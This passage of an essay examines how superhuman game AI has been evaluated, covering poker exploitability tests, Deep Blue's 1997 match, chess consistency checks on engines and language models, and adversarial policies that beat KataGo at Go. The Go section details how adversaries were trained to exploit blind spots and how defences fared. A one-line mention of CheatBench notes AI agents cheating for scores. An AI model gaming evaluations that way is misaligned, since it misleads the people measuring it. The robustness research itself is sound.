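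Researchers could not calculate the exploitability of these programs, so they compared them by playing them against each other. They did this mainly at the Annual Computer Poker Competition, which began in 2006 alongside the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In the 2016 competition the leading no-limit programs were very close. Baby Tartanian8, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat the runner-up, Slumbot, by 12, and Act1, in third place, lost to those two by an average of 17.

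Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested such programs with a method they named local best response. The tester is given the probability that the program would take each action with each possible hand. After each of the program's actions, the tester uses these probabilities to update the odds of each hand the program might hold. It then picks the action that would earn the most if nobody bet again in that hand. This assumption is crude, but the tester still plays legal poker, so its average winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

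Slumbot lost 4,020 a hand in the most damaging version of the test, and Act1 lost 3,302. Two older Alberta programs lost still more. Lisý and Bowling conclude with 97.5 percent confidence that all four had an exploitability above 3,180, more than four times the 750 that a player loses by always folding. Most of the losses came from the programs' grouping of hands, since the tester won nearly as much when it used only simple bet sizes that the programs had prepared for.

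The test did not include the competition's winner, Baby Tartanian8. Lisý and Bowling approached the developers of all three top programs, but only those of Slumbot and Act1 could take part before the deadline. Although they had no measurement to support it, Lisý and Bowling expected Baby Tartanian8 to be highly exploitable too, because its developers had simplified its strategy to fit the competition's limit on disk space.

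A poor result for the tester is much weaker evidence than a good one. Lisý and Bowling also built a program that kept every hand distinct but used very few bet sizes. When they restricted the tester to the same sizes, it lost 536 a hand, although an exact calculation showed that a perfect opponent using those sizes would win 90. When the tester could choose from more bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403 a hand.

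### DeepStack

DeepStack, another program from Alberta and its collaborators in Prague, solves the next part of the hand afresh at each decision instead of preparing a full strategy in advance. A neural network estimates the value of what comes later. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) proved in *DeepStack* that, with accurate estimates and enough computing, this method can come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium. They acknowledge, however, that the guarantee doesn't hold when the program considers only a few bet sizes, as it does to play at human speed.

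In November and December 2016, DeepStack played 33 professionals from 17 countries. The team asked each of them to play 3,000 hands and offered prizes to the best three. Only 11 finished, and the players completed 44,852 hands in total. DeepStack won by an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of 220.

To reduce that margin, the team used a method called AIVAT, which removes some of the luck. If a card raises the program's estimated prospects by 6 big blinds, AIVAT subtracts 6 from the result of the hand. It makes similar corrections for the program's own random choices, whose probabilities the team knows, but it can't for a human's choices. The corrections average zero over all possible outcomes, so they don't bias the result even when the estimates are poor. The adjusted win rate was 486, with a margin of error of 40. Without AIVAT, the same precision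 would have taken about thirty times as many hands. DeepStack's lead over the best of the 11 finishers was 70, too little to be statistically significant.

Moravčík and colleagues also tested DeepStack against local best response, which lost at least 350 a hand with every set of bets they allowed it. They conclude that finding DeepStack's flaws, if it has any, takes a more sophisticated search, but they say the experiments don't prove it flawless. The earlier programs all lost heavily to local best response, so DeepStack did better than they did, but the test sets no upper limit on how much DeepStack could lose.

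### Libratus

In January 2017 Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon, played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in heads-up no-limit hold'em. The professionals shared $200,000, most of it divided according to their results. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that Libratus won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand and beat each professional individually. If the hands are independent, the probability of a result this good by luck was about 1 in 5,000.

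Libratus began each hand with a strategy prepared in advance and worked out a more detailed one as the hand went on. Each night it computed replies to the bet sizes its opponents had used most, so a weakness they found one day might be gone the next. These nightly updates helped Libratus win, but because of them the match didn't measure a single fixed strategy.

In the main text of the article, Brown and Sandholm report exploitability only for scaled-down forms of poker. In one small game, rounding the opponent's bets to the nearest prepared size left an exploitability of 1,465, and the technique they used in Libratus reduced it to 119. This is good evidence that the technique works, but it doesn't show how exploitable Libratus is in the full game.

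The two teams disagreed about which further tests were worth running. In a public question session, Sandholm and Brown (2017), in *Science AMA Series*, complained that nobody had shown DeepStack beating an earlier program. They said the DeepStack team had refused their offer of a match against Baby Tartanian8. They saw no point in paying for more matches between Libratus and other programs, since it had already beaten Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier program, by 63 and had also beaten top human specialists.

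Moravčík and colleagues had argued against relying on such matches, because two players can break even when one is unbeatable and the other is easy to beat. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an equilibrium strategy only breaks even against a player who almost always throws rock. Slumbot and Act1 were likewise nearly level in direct play, but their losses to local best response differed by up to 1,300. For judging worst-case performance, this argument is the stronger one. Libratus's win over Baby Tartanian8 shows that Libratus was the better player of the two, but nobody had measured Baby Tartanian8's weaknesses.

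### Pluribus and the problem of a third player

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) moved on to six-player no-limit hold'em with a program named Pluribus. With more than two players, a Nash equilibrium no longer protects the person who plays it. An opponent who alone departs from the equilibrium still can't gain by it, but the money they lose may go to a third player, and others may lose money too.

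If players choose strategies from different equilibria, the combination may also not be an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm's example is a game in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. With three players and a clock face for the ring, the positions 12, 4 and 8 form an equilibrium, and so do 1, 5 and 9, and 2, 6 and 10. If each player chooses from a different one of these, they may end up at 12, 5 and 10. The player at 12 is only two hours from the nearest neighbour and would do better to move to half past one. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

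CFR is also no longer guaranteed to reach an equilibrium when there are three or more players. For six-player poker, Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed to beat elite professionals consistently in practice, and measured success by match results rather than exploitability.

They ran two experiments, both with AIVAT, which reduced the variance about ninefold (Brown and Sandholm, 2019, *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*). In one, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13, and won by 48 with a standard error of 25. In the other, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won by 32 with a standard error of 15. Both results are significant on the one-sided test the researchers used, but on a two-sided test the result against five humans would narrowly miss the usual 95 percent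 level. The evidence that Pluribus wins is therefore weaker than the evidence for DeepStack or Libratus, although 48 is a very high win rate in the six-player game.

Brown and Sandholm take the program's steady results over the 12 days as a sign that the humans couldn't find a weakness to exploit. But the professionals had less than two weeks and no access to the program's probabilities, which Lisý and Bowling's tester needed. Outsiders can't easily run that test, because the researchers published a detailed outline of the program but withheld the code. They feared that people would use it to cheat at online poker, which is a sensible reason, but the test still needs to be done.

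### After the final milestone

In Scientific American's *Humans Fold* (July 2019), Brown said the team would "close the books on poker" because the six-player game was the last milestone left. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) had already introduced a variant of CFR that outperformed CFR+ in every game tested, and Pluribus used a related variant. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents CFR+ and the limit hold'em result as established background for economists.

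Poker is also used again, now to compare language models, in the arena that Google announced in August 2025. The models play one another, as programs did in the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Slumbot finished just ahead of Act1 in that competition in 2016, but the results did not show that either program could lose thousands of milli-big-blinds per hand.

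## Superhuman by match result: chess

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. IBM's evidence was these six games. It had no proof like the checkers team's, and no calculation like the limit poker team's of how much its program could lose to an ideal opponent. IBM retired the machine before anyone could arrange more games. Chess programs have since become much stronger than any human, but we know this from later matches and millions of games between programs, not from the 1997 match.

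### Six games in New York

Kasparov had already beaten the team's machines in two matches. He won both games of the first, in 1989. In the second, in Philadelphia in February 1996, he lost the first game to Deep Blue but won the match 4–2. IBM's paper *Deep Blue* describes how the team then expanded the machine's endgame databases, hired more grandmasters and improved the evaluation function, the formula that scores the positions where a search stops.

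Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, says in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005) that the grandmaster Joel Benjamin played against the machine daily, taking back moves until he found its mistakes. The program rewarded putting rooks on an open file (a column with no pawns in the way), as most chess books recommend. Benjamin explained that it is sometimes better to line up pieces on a file that is still closed and choose when to open it. Hsu added a bonus for this to the chip's scoring, and says that Deep Blue used the idea to wear Kasparov down in the second game. By then the evaluation function had about 3,000 terms.

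*Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports that Deep Blue had 512 chess chips and examined roughly 200 million positions a second. The match took place in Manhattan from 3 to 11 May 1997, under normal tournament time limits. The prize fund was $1.1 million, with $700,000 for the winner. IBM was both a contestant and the sponsor, so it paid all the officials. Schaeffer and Plaat thought this was a fair concern, but noted that Kasparov had not complained about it in 1996, when he won.

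Kasparov won the first game. In the second, Deep Blue outplayed him and he resigned, but chess players on the internet soon found that he could have forced a draw from the final position. The next three games were draws, although Kasparov missed at least one win in the fourth. In the sixth, he made a mistake on his seventh move and resigned after nineteen moves.

After the third game, Kasparov suggested that humans might have chosen some of Deep Blue's moves in the second. He could not see how a machine that found a subtle bishop move could then overlook an easy draw. Schaeffer and Plaat attribute both to the machine's search. Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on the bishop move instead of the usual three because its first choice had begun to look worse, and everything that mattered was within its search depth. The draw was a few moves beyond that depth. This explanation is convincing, but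 outsiders couldn't check it at the time. In *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, Kasparov complained that he still had not received the complete printouts of the machine's calculations.

Kasparov lost the deciding sixth game after letting Deep Blue, playing White, give up a knight for a pawn and a long attack. Schaeffer and Plaat think he mixed up the order of two familiar moves. Hsu thinks he gambled that Deep Blue would play the attack badly, like the commercial programs of the day, which tended to win back material instead of attacking. Deep Blue's team had studied the same position two months earlier and knew that their machine would keep attacking. Keene (1997), in *Blue funk*, adds that one of Kasparov's former assistants had recently published an analysis that found enough defensive chances for Black.

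### What six games can show

Suppose two equal players each win a quarter of their games and draw the other half. Each game is then like two coin flips, with half a point for every head. Two heads make a win, one makes a draw and none makes a loss. Six games are twelve flips, and a score of 3½ or more requires at least seven heads. There are 4,096 equally likely sequences, of which 924 have exactly six heads. Half of the remainder have seven or more:

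(4,096 − 924) / (2 × 4,096) ≈ 0.39

An equal opponent would therefore do at least as well as Deep Blue about 39 percent of the time.

Under the Elo formula, Deep Blue's score of 58 percent corresponds to a lead of about 58 rating points. Under the same assumptions as before, the score in a single game has a standard deviation of 0.354, so the average over six games has a standard error of 0.354/√6, or 0.144. This gives a rough 95 percent interval of 30 to 87 percent for the true score, which means Deep Blue could have been anywhere from about 150 rating points weaker than Kasparov to about 325 stronger. Since Kasparov was rated 2820, that range includes both the level of an ordinary strong grandmaster and a level above that of any human in history.

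At the same scoring rate, ruling out that the two players were equally strong would have taken about 70 games. Even the ten-game rematch Kasparov wanted would have ruled it out only with a score of 7½–2½ or wider.

The calculation also treats the games as independent, which they were not. Kasparov later wrote that the second game had left a scar and spoiled his concentration for the rest of the match. If he had found the draw in that game and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3. Schaeffer and Plaat, who admired the machine, believed that Kasparov had played better chess but wasted his opportunities. They concluded that Deep Blue could compete with him but had not yet shown it could beat other top grandmasters, such as Anatoly Karpov, whose style might have caused it trouble.

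### Two rematches that never happened

Kasparov asked for a rematch of ten games over twenty days, with an organiser other than IBM. He also wanted to see the logs of ten Deep Blue games against a neutral opponent beforehand. The team would not commit to a rematch. "There are a lot of great chess players," team member Joe Hoane said in Deseret News' *IBM team won't commit to Kasparov rematch*. In September 1997 IBM ended the project, and a spokeswoman said its scientists wanted to move on to "other grand challenges", according to a Reuters report reproduced in *Kasparov vs. IBM's Deep Blue*. Another statement compared the win to climbing Mount Everest. Kasparov replied that each side had won one match and accused IBM of taking its profits and running.

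Schaeffer and Plaat report that IBM valued the free publicity from the match at $500 million. A second win would have added little to that, and a loss could have undone much of it. This doesn't prove that IBM was afraid of losing, but the company could stop at the most flattering moment whether or not the scientific question was settled.

The second rematch failed for a different reason. After leaving IBM, Hsu spent what he called a small personal fortune on the rights to the chess chip to take up Kasparov's challenge himself. *Awaiting foreign flavours* (Quah, 2000) summarises Hsu's open letter about what followed. Hsu says that Kasparov's agent ruled out a match for the world title, gave vague answers for a while, and finally wrote that Kasparov did "not want to be involved in any way". This is only Hsu's account, but it means that IBM was not solely responsible for the lack of a rematch.

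Accounts differ on what happened to Deep Blue. Ensmenger (2011) writes in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* that IBM took it apart immediately after the match. Keene reported in October 1997 that IBM was using it to analyse financial and medical data, and according to IBM's own history it went to the Smithsonian. Deep Blue never played in public again, so its strength in 1997 is a case of measurement debt. Anyone can analyse its six games with a modern program, but nobody can now play the seventy games that would have settled how strong it was.

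### How programs became superhuman

Teams other than Deep Blue's settled whether a program could beat the best humans. In 2002 the new world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, drew an eight-game match in Bahrain with Fritz, a commercial program (Friedel, 2022, *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)*). Kasparov also drew with programs the following year. In 2005 Hydra, which ran on special hardware, beat the English grandmaster Michael Adams 5½–½. Kramnik lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz in Bonn in late 2006, without winning a game. He overlooked a mate in one in the second game, but The Washington Times (2006) judged that the program outplayed him in the last.

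Here are the results with the same coin-flip calculation applied to each.

| Match | Program's score | Chance that an equal player would do at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue–Kasparov, 1996 | 2 of 6 | 93% |
| Deep Blue–Kasparov, 1997 | 3½ of 6 | 39% |
| Fritz–Kramnik, 2002 | 4 of 8 | 60% |
| Hydra–Adams, 2005 | 5½ of 6 | 0.3% |
| Deep Fritz–Kramnik, 2006 | 4 of 6 | 19% |

Only Hydra's result is strong evidence by itself, though Adams was never world champion. Deep Fritz's win in Bonn could easily have been luck. It persuaded people partly because the program was a commercial product and the trend was clear. Müller (2020), in *Historical riddle*, calls the Bonn match the last big one between a human and a machine. Computer scientist Monty Newborn, one of the organisers, thought it might also end interest in improving chess programs, according to Engadget's *Computer beats world chess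 champion, moving on to poker and go*.

Interest continued because programs could play one another. In May 2026 the blitz (fast chess) list of CCRL (2026), a team that tests chess programs, drew on 1,961,809 games between 2,782 programs. The open-source program Stockfish was first with a rating of 3792, give or take 10. Taken literally, that is 972 points above Kasparov's 1997 rating, and by the Elo formula he would score about one point in 270 games against Stockfish.

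That comparison is too precise, because Kasparov never played in this pool. The same organisation's list for Fischer random chess, in which the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order, puts Stockfish above 4100 (*The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)*, 2026), but that does not mean it plays the shuffled game 300 points better than standard chess. The lists do establish that each generation of programs beats the one before it over thousands of games, and the generation of 2006 was already at least level with the world champion. This evidence is indirect, but much stronger than any single match. Kasparov later wrote that the period of real competition between humans and machines had been short, and that an ordinary smartphone app can now be stronger than Deep Blue.

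### Strong play and perfect play

A rating of 3792 doesn't show whether chess is a win for White or a draw with perfect play. Chess programs can find the exact result of a position only near the end of a game, by looking it up in an endgame tablebase. Programmers compute tablebases by working backwards from checkmate, much as the checkers team built its databases, but a chess tablebase can also record how many moves a win takes.

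Hsu describes an experiment in which Ken Thompson, who built early tablebases at Bell Labs, gave a grandmaster the stronger side of an endgame that White could win within 50 moves. The grandmaster failed to win in time because the machine always chose the defence that lasted longest. The program plays such positions perfectly, which is a higher standard than superhuman play.

Complete tablebases now cover every chess position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. That is more than 400 trillion positions, but a game starts with 32 pieces, and the mathematician John Tromp estimates that about 5 × 10⁴⁴ positions are legal. The tablebases therefore cover around one position in 10³⁰, compared with one in thirteen million for the checkers databases. Nobody is close to connecting the chess tablebases to the starting position with a forward search. Chess is not even weakly solved, and nobody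 can calculate how often Stockfish would lose to a perfect opponent.

### The racing fruit fly

Some researchers thought the contest had been a distraction. In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed because it is simple and convenient to study. John McCarthy, who gave the field its name, liked the comparison but thought his colleagues had misused chess. A month after Kasparov's defeat, he wrote in *AI as Sport* (McCarthy 1997) that chess programming had developed as if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing. There would be some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". He had already complained in a draft (McCarthy 1989) that chess programming had taken on the character of a sport and a business.

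McCarthy's complaint was specific. He listed three things human players do that he thought programs would need for harder problems:

- They consider only the promising moves. Early programs did this too, but sometimes discarded good moves, so around 1969 programmers began to examine every move and relied on faster computers.
- They notice that a move is bad for the same reason as in a similar position. An early Soviet program could do this. Later programs instead rejected the same moves millions of times over.
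- They divide the board into parts and analyse each more or less separately. McCarthy pointed out that a person could play almost as well on a board 32 squares wide, while programs of the time could not search it deeply.

As a remedy, he proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, such as one second per move on identical machines, so that a program could win only through better ideas.

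Ensmenger, a historian of computing, argues that the method programmers chose for chess distracted researchers from work that would have taught them more, and that computer chess produced little fundamental theory. Shannon's 1950 paper described two ways to play, one that examines every move to a fixed depth and another that selects moves as a human would. Shannon preferred the second but worked out the first in detail. The first was easy to program and hard to break, and it improved with each new computer. Chess also had ratings, tournaments and a large public, so progress was easy to display at a time when other parts of AI had little to show. By the early 1970s programmers had nearly abandoned the selective approach. Ensmenger writes that chess never had a second scientific career, as Drosophila did when geneticists took it up to study wild populations.

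Much of this is right. People learned very little about how humans think from Deep Blue's win, and Hsu agrees that the team wasn't trying to build an intelligent machine. He remarks that in a disaster Kasparov would have run for his life, while Deep Blue would have kept computing. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, quoted by Ensmenger, had once believed that chess required thought but later decided that it didn't. Shannon had foreseen that people might respond this way. The secrecy was also a loss, though Hsu and two colleagues published a detailed description of the machine in 2002.

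I would put less weight on the claim that chess crowded out better science, because it depends on work that nobody did. Programmers dropped the selective approach because it made their programs play worse, which showed how hard it is to discard moves safely. Hsu began by caring only about speed but found that to beat Kasparov he also had to add chess knowledge, which became more valuable as the search got deeper. McCarthy thought that dividing the board was absolutely necessary for Go, but the programs that later beat the best Go players had no separate procedure for it. The search methods were also useful outside chess, since the proofs for checkers and Othello both relied on them.

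IBM credits Deep Blue with advances in drug development, financial modelling and data mining. But IBM was selling computers for those purposes and does not say which of Deep Blue's techniques led to the advances, so its claim is weak evidence for the value of chess research.

### What researchers found when they came back

A few years after Ensmenger wrote in 2011, neural networks that taught themselves chess renewed research interest in the game. Researchers could now ask what such a network had learned, and they had plenty of stronger-than-human play to study.

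In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players lack. They defined a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, so a position can contain more or less of it. They searched for directions that separate the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from the ones it rejected. They kept a concept only if it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games and if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples.

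Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles that illustrated the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often the second time, with gains of between 6 and 42 percentage points. Each round had at most 16 puzzles, and the smallest gain amounts to one extra puzzle. No control group of grandmasters did the puzzles without seeing the answers, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Still, the study was a direct attempt to get knowledge from chess that people could take away, as Simon and McCarthy had wanted.

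In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Its network can propose a move without any search, and they tested whether it does so by recognising patterns or in some way looks ahead. Using about 22,000 difficult puzzles, they replaced the network's internal activity for one square at a time with activity from a slightly different position. The choice of move changed most when they did this to certain squares, including the one where the player's following move would land. They also trained a simple program to read the network's internal activity, and it identified the best move two turns ahead 92 percent of the time.

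So a network can learn to look ahead without anyone programming it to. But the puzzles all had a single best line of play, so the result may not carry over to quiet positions with many reasonable moves.

A third line of work deals with a problem that superhuman play creates. If no human can tell whether a program's evaluation of a position is right, how can anyone find its mistakes? Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, compared evaluations that ought to agree, which requires no knowledge of the right answer. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe the four checks:

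1. If a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it.
2. Without pawns or castling rights, rotating or reflecting the board should change nothing.
3. If the two sides swap pieces, they should also swap evaluations.
4. After the program's own recommended move, its evaluation should hardly change.

Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish violated all four. At least one of two conflicting evaluations must be wrong, even if nobody knows which.

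Hu and colleagues recount that Méndez and colleagues found similar inconsistencies in Stockfish on more than 40,000 positions. When Martin and colleagues later repeated the test, they found them again, but only when the program searched 10 moves deep (counting each player's moves separately). Deeper searches made it much more consistent, and for every position there was a depth beyond which the conflicts disappeared. The errors are therefore better evidence of how Stockfish performs with a shallow search than of how it performs at full strength. Passing the checks also proves little, because a program that rated every position as equal would pass them all.

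Each of these studies required access to the program itself. Stockfish and Leela are free to download, and Schut's team worked largely at DeepMind, which made AlphaZero, but nobody can run any of these tests on Deep Blue.

### Language models at the chessboard

Chess is a useful benchmark again because language models play far worse than Stockfish. In the first tournament in Google's arena, in August 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the arena's chess ratings, which compare language models only with each other. Models do much better when combined with search. Hu and colleagues cite work by Schultz and colleagues, who reached grandmaster level this way while examining far fewer positions than a conventional program.

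Hu and colleagues tested whether language models judge positions consistently. In November 2025 they gave six models positions written as text, asked how far ahead White was in hundredths of a pawn, and compared the answers with Stockfish's. The two most accurate models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, were off by an average of 3.3 and 3.6 pawns, and Grok 4.1 Fast by 7.4. On positions from the openings of real games, the best two were off by only about 1.1 pawns. The other positions came mostly from random moves. These positions are less likely to have appeared in the models' training data, but they are also often more lopsided, which alone would make the errors larger.

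The models failed most strikingly when Hu and colleagues rotated the board. They gave each model 500 positions without pawns, and the same positions rotated by 180 degrees, which should not change who is winning. They counted a pair as consistent if the two evaluations were within three pawns of each other, a generous allowance. The best model was consistent on 10.6 percent of the pairs and the worst on 1.6 percent. Often the models did not evaluate the rotated position. Of the 1,367 responses without an evaluation, 1,324 called the position illegal or impossible, and 818 reported an extra king that was not there. The models had evidently misread the text description of the board, which lists the pieces row by row and looks unusual when White's king is at the far end.

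Accuracy was a poor guide to other abilities. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked fifth of the six models in accuracy, but it rejected 96 percent of illegal positions, the highest share. DeepSeek Chat rejected only 44 percent and confidently scored the rest.

Each model saw every input only once, so some of the inconsistency may be random variation. Five of the six answered without step-by-step reasoning, and developers have since released much stronger models, so the results are best read as a description of these models' quick answers in late 2025. The test will stay useful longer than the scores, because anyone can generate new positions and a model can't pass by memorising famous games.

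## Superhuman on average, beatable in the worst case: Go

Go programs overtook the best human players in 2016 and 2017, and the world's top professional now takes a handicap to play one. In 2022, however, researchers trained a program that beat one of the strongest Go programs in 97 games out of 100, although amateurs could easily beat the new program. The researchers could do this because other developers had published Go programs after DeepMind, whose programs won the 2016 and 2017 matches, stopped competing.

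### AlphaGo's matches and retirement

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the top Go professionals, by four games to one. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, recalls the program's 37th move in the second game, which commentators almost unanimously said no human would play. DeepMind's engineers estimated the chance of a human choosing it at one in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game.

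In May 2017 an improved version of AlphaGo played Ke Jie, the world number one, in Wuzhen, China. According to *從擊敗棋王到攻克科學難題 DeepMind解密AI學習進化史* (Wu, 2026), Ke had put his chances at 60 to 70 percent. He lost all three games, the last on 27 May.

Neither match is strong evidence by itself. The scoring rules prevent draws, so an equally strong player would win at least four games out of five about 19 percent of the time, and three out of three 12.5 percent of the time. Better evidence comes from ELF OpenGo, a program that other researchers built using DeepMind's published methods. It won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, which an equally strong player would do about once in a million attempts.

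On the day of Ke's last game, Hassabis and Silver announced in *AlphaGo's next move* (2017) that AlphaGo would play no more matches. They called the Wuzhen games "the highest possible pinnacle for AlphaGo as a competitive program". They said the team would now work on general algorithms that might help scientists find cures, save energy or invent new materials. IBM had given much the same reason for retiring Deep Blue twenty years earlier.

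DeepMind released fifty games that AlphaGo had played against itself, and promised one more paper and a tool showing the program's analysis of positions. It did not release the program, so outsiders could study AlphaGo's style but not train an adversary against it.

### KataGo

Hassabis and Silver hoped that other developers would use the paper to build strong programs, and several did. The most important is KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that an early version of KataGo beat ELF OpenGo and another open program, Leela Zero, after the equivalent of 513 days of training on one graphics chip. The strongest network of 2022 had trained for the equivalent of over 15,000 days. Anyone can download the finished program and the networks the project saved earlier in training.

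KataGo works much like DeepMind's AlphaZero. A neural network takes a position, assigns a probability to each possible next move and estimates who will win. A search then looks ahead, mostly at moves the network rates highly. Programmers measure search in visits, each of which adds roughly one position to those the program examines before it moves. Without any search, the 2022 network plays about as well as one of Europe's top hundred players. With 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than any human.

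KataGo learns by playing against itself. After each game, training adjusts the network so that it better predicts the eventual winner and the moves the search chose.

Researchers still use KataGo. *CheatBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents cheat to get a good score, uses it as the opponent in its Go tasks.

### An adversary for one opponent

Wang and colleagues tested whether a program this far above human level still had weaknesses that a much weaker player could exploit. They gave their adversary grey-box access, which meant it could enter any position into KataGo's network and see the output, but could not see the numbers inside the network. KataGo was also frozen, so it did not learn from its losses. Anyone who runs a copy of a program on their own computer has this much access.

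The adversary started from a network with random values and learned by playing against KataGo instead of itself. It trained only on its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. It would have learned little from losing every game to the strongest KataGo network, so the team began with an early, weaker one. Each time the adversary won often enough, they moved it on to a later network, and eventually to opponents that also looked ahead. They could train it in these stages only because the KataGo project had kept and published its old networks.

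The first successful adversary exploited a scoring rule. Under the computer rules used to train KataGo, a game ends when both players pass, and an area counts as territory only if it contains no enemy stones, not even stones that human players would agree are lost. The adversary left stray stones in the areas KataGo controlled. KataGo passed without removing them, and the adversary then passed too and won with the territory in one small corner. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13 percent as much computing as KataGo's.

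A critic could reasonably object that this was a dispute about scoring, so the team added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. The team then repeated the procedure against that version, and the second adversary found a weakness in ordinary play.

### The cyclic group

Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures every stone in it. A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty points, because the opponent can never fill both. Much of the skill in Go is judging which groups are safe and which need another move.

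The second adversary begins by making a small group in an area where KataGo is strong. KataGo surrounds it, as a good player might, and its surrounding stones eventually form a closed ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many chances to save the ring but never detects the danger. The ring loses its liberties one by one, and when the last is gone, the adversary captures the whole ring, which is usually large enough to decide the game.

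KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of such a game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when even a beginner could see it coming.

The adversary loses to amateurs, but with 600 visits per move it won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo, which used 4,096. It has learned to set up one kind of position that KataGo misjudges, and otherwise plays poorly. By the Elo formula, its score would put it about 620 points above KataGo and therefore far above every human player. But the formula relies on the assumption that whoever beats the champion can also beat the people the champion beats, which is false here.

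The team also looked for the error inside the network. They compared KataGo's internal activity on a cyclic position with its activity on a position that differed by one stone and had no ring. The activity was fairly similar up to the 25th layer, then diverged sharply in a few places in the 26th. This may indicate where the misjudgement arises, but it doesn't yet explain it.

### Other programs, and a human

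The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should win almost no games against programs that strong.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, then studied the adversary's games and learned to play the attack without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program that other people ran. He also won after giving it a nine-stone handicap, so KataGo had nine stones on the board before he placed his first. A human professional with that advantage would beat practically any opponent. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

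Other players have since used the attack against several programs, including FineArt, a closed program owned by the Chinese company Tencent. So an attacker can find a weakness in an open program and use it against a closed one.

### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from cyclic positions. Within months the original adversary could hardly win. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether this and two other defences would also withstand new adversaries. They expected Go to be a favourable case for defence, since the programs are far better than humans, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the weakness to be fixed was already known.

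They defined a robust Go program in three ways:

- Human robustness: nobody can lead the program into a losing blunder that a human would not make.
- Training-compute robustness: training an adversary that beats the program takes a large amount of computing.
- Inference-compute robustness: the program can efficiently overcome its weaknesses by searching more before each move.

The second and third definitions are matters of degree. The second takes into account how hard a weakness is to find, as does the training measure that Timbers and colleagues added to exploitability.

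The first defence came from KataGo's developers, who trained the program on positions that people had set up by hand. The December 2023 network never lost to the original adversary. But when Tseng and colleagues continued training that adversary against the defended program, its win rate rose to 92 percent. The extra training used 8 percent as much computing as the defence, and the attack changed only slightly.

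They also found a weakness that did not involve rings. KataGo sometimes gives away two stones, apparently expecting to capture one in return. But the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids that capture, and the adversary uses the delay to rescue stones that had seemed lost. The network receives information about which moves this rule forbids, so the mistake is hard to explain.

The second defence ran for nine rounds. In each round, the team trained KataGo until it could beat the latest adversary, with 18 percent of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself, and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. Each new KataGo generally beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, provided it searched at least a little. After the ninth round, the team trained a separate adversary, using less than 5 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. It won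 81 percent of its games against KataGo with 512 visits.

The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs whose design is public use convolutional networks, which build up a picture of the board from small neighbouring patches. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large groups. So Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points on the board directly. The program won two of three games against professionals. According to the project's website, it is just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. After further training against this program, an adversary won 78 percent of their games, again with a cyclic attack.

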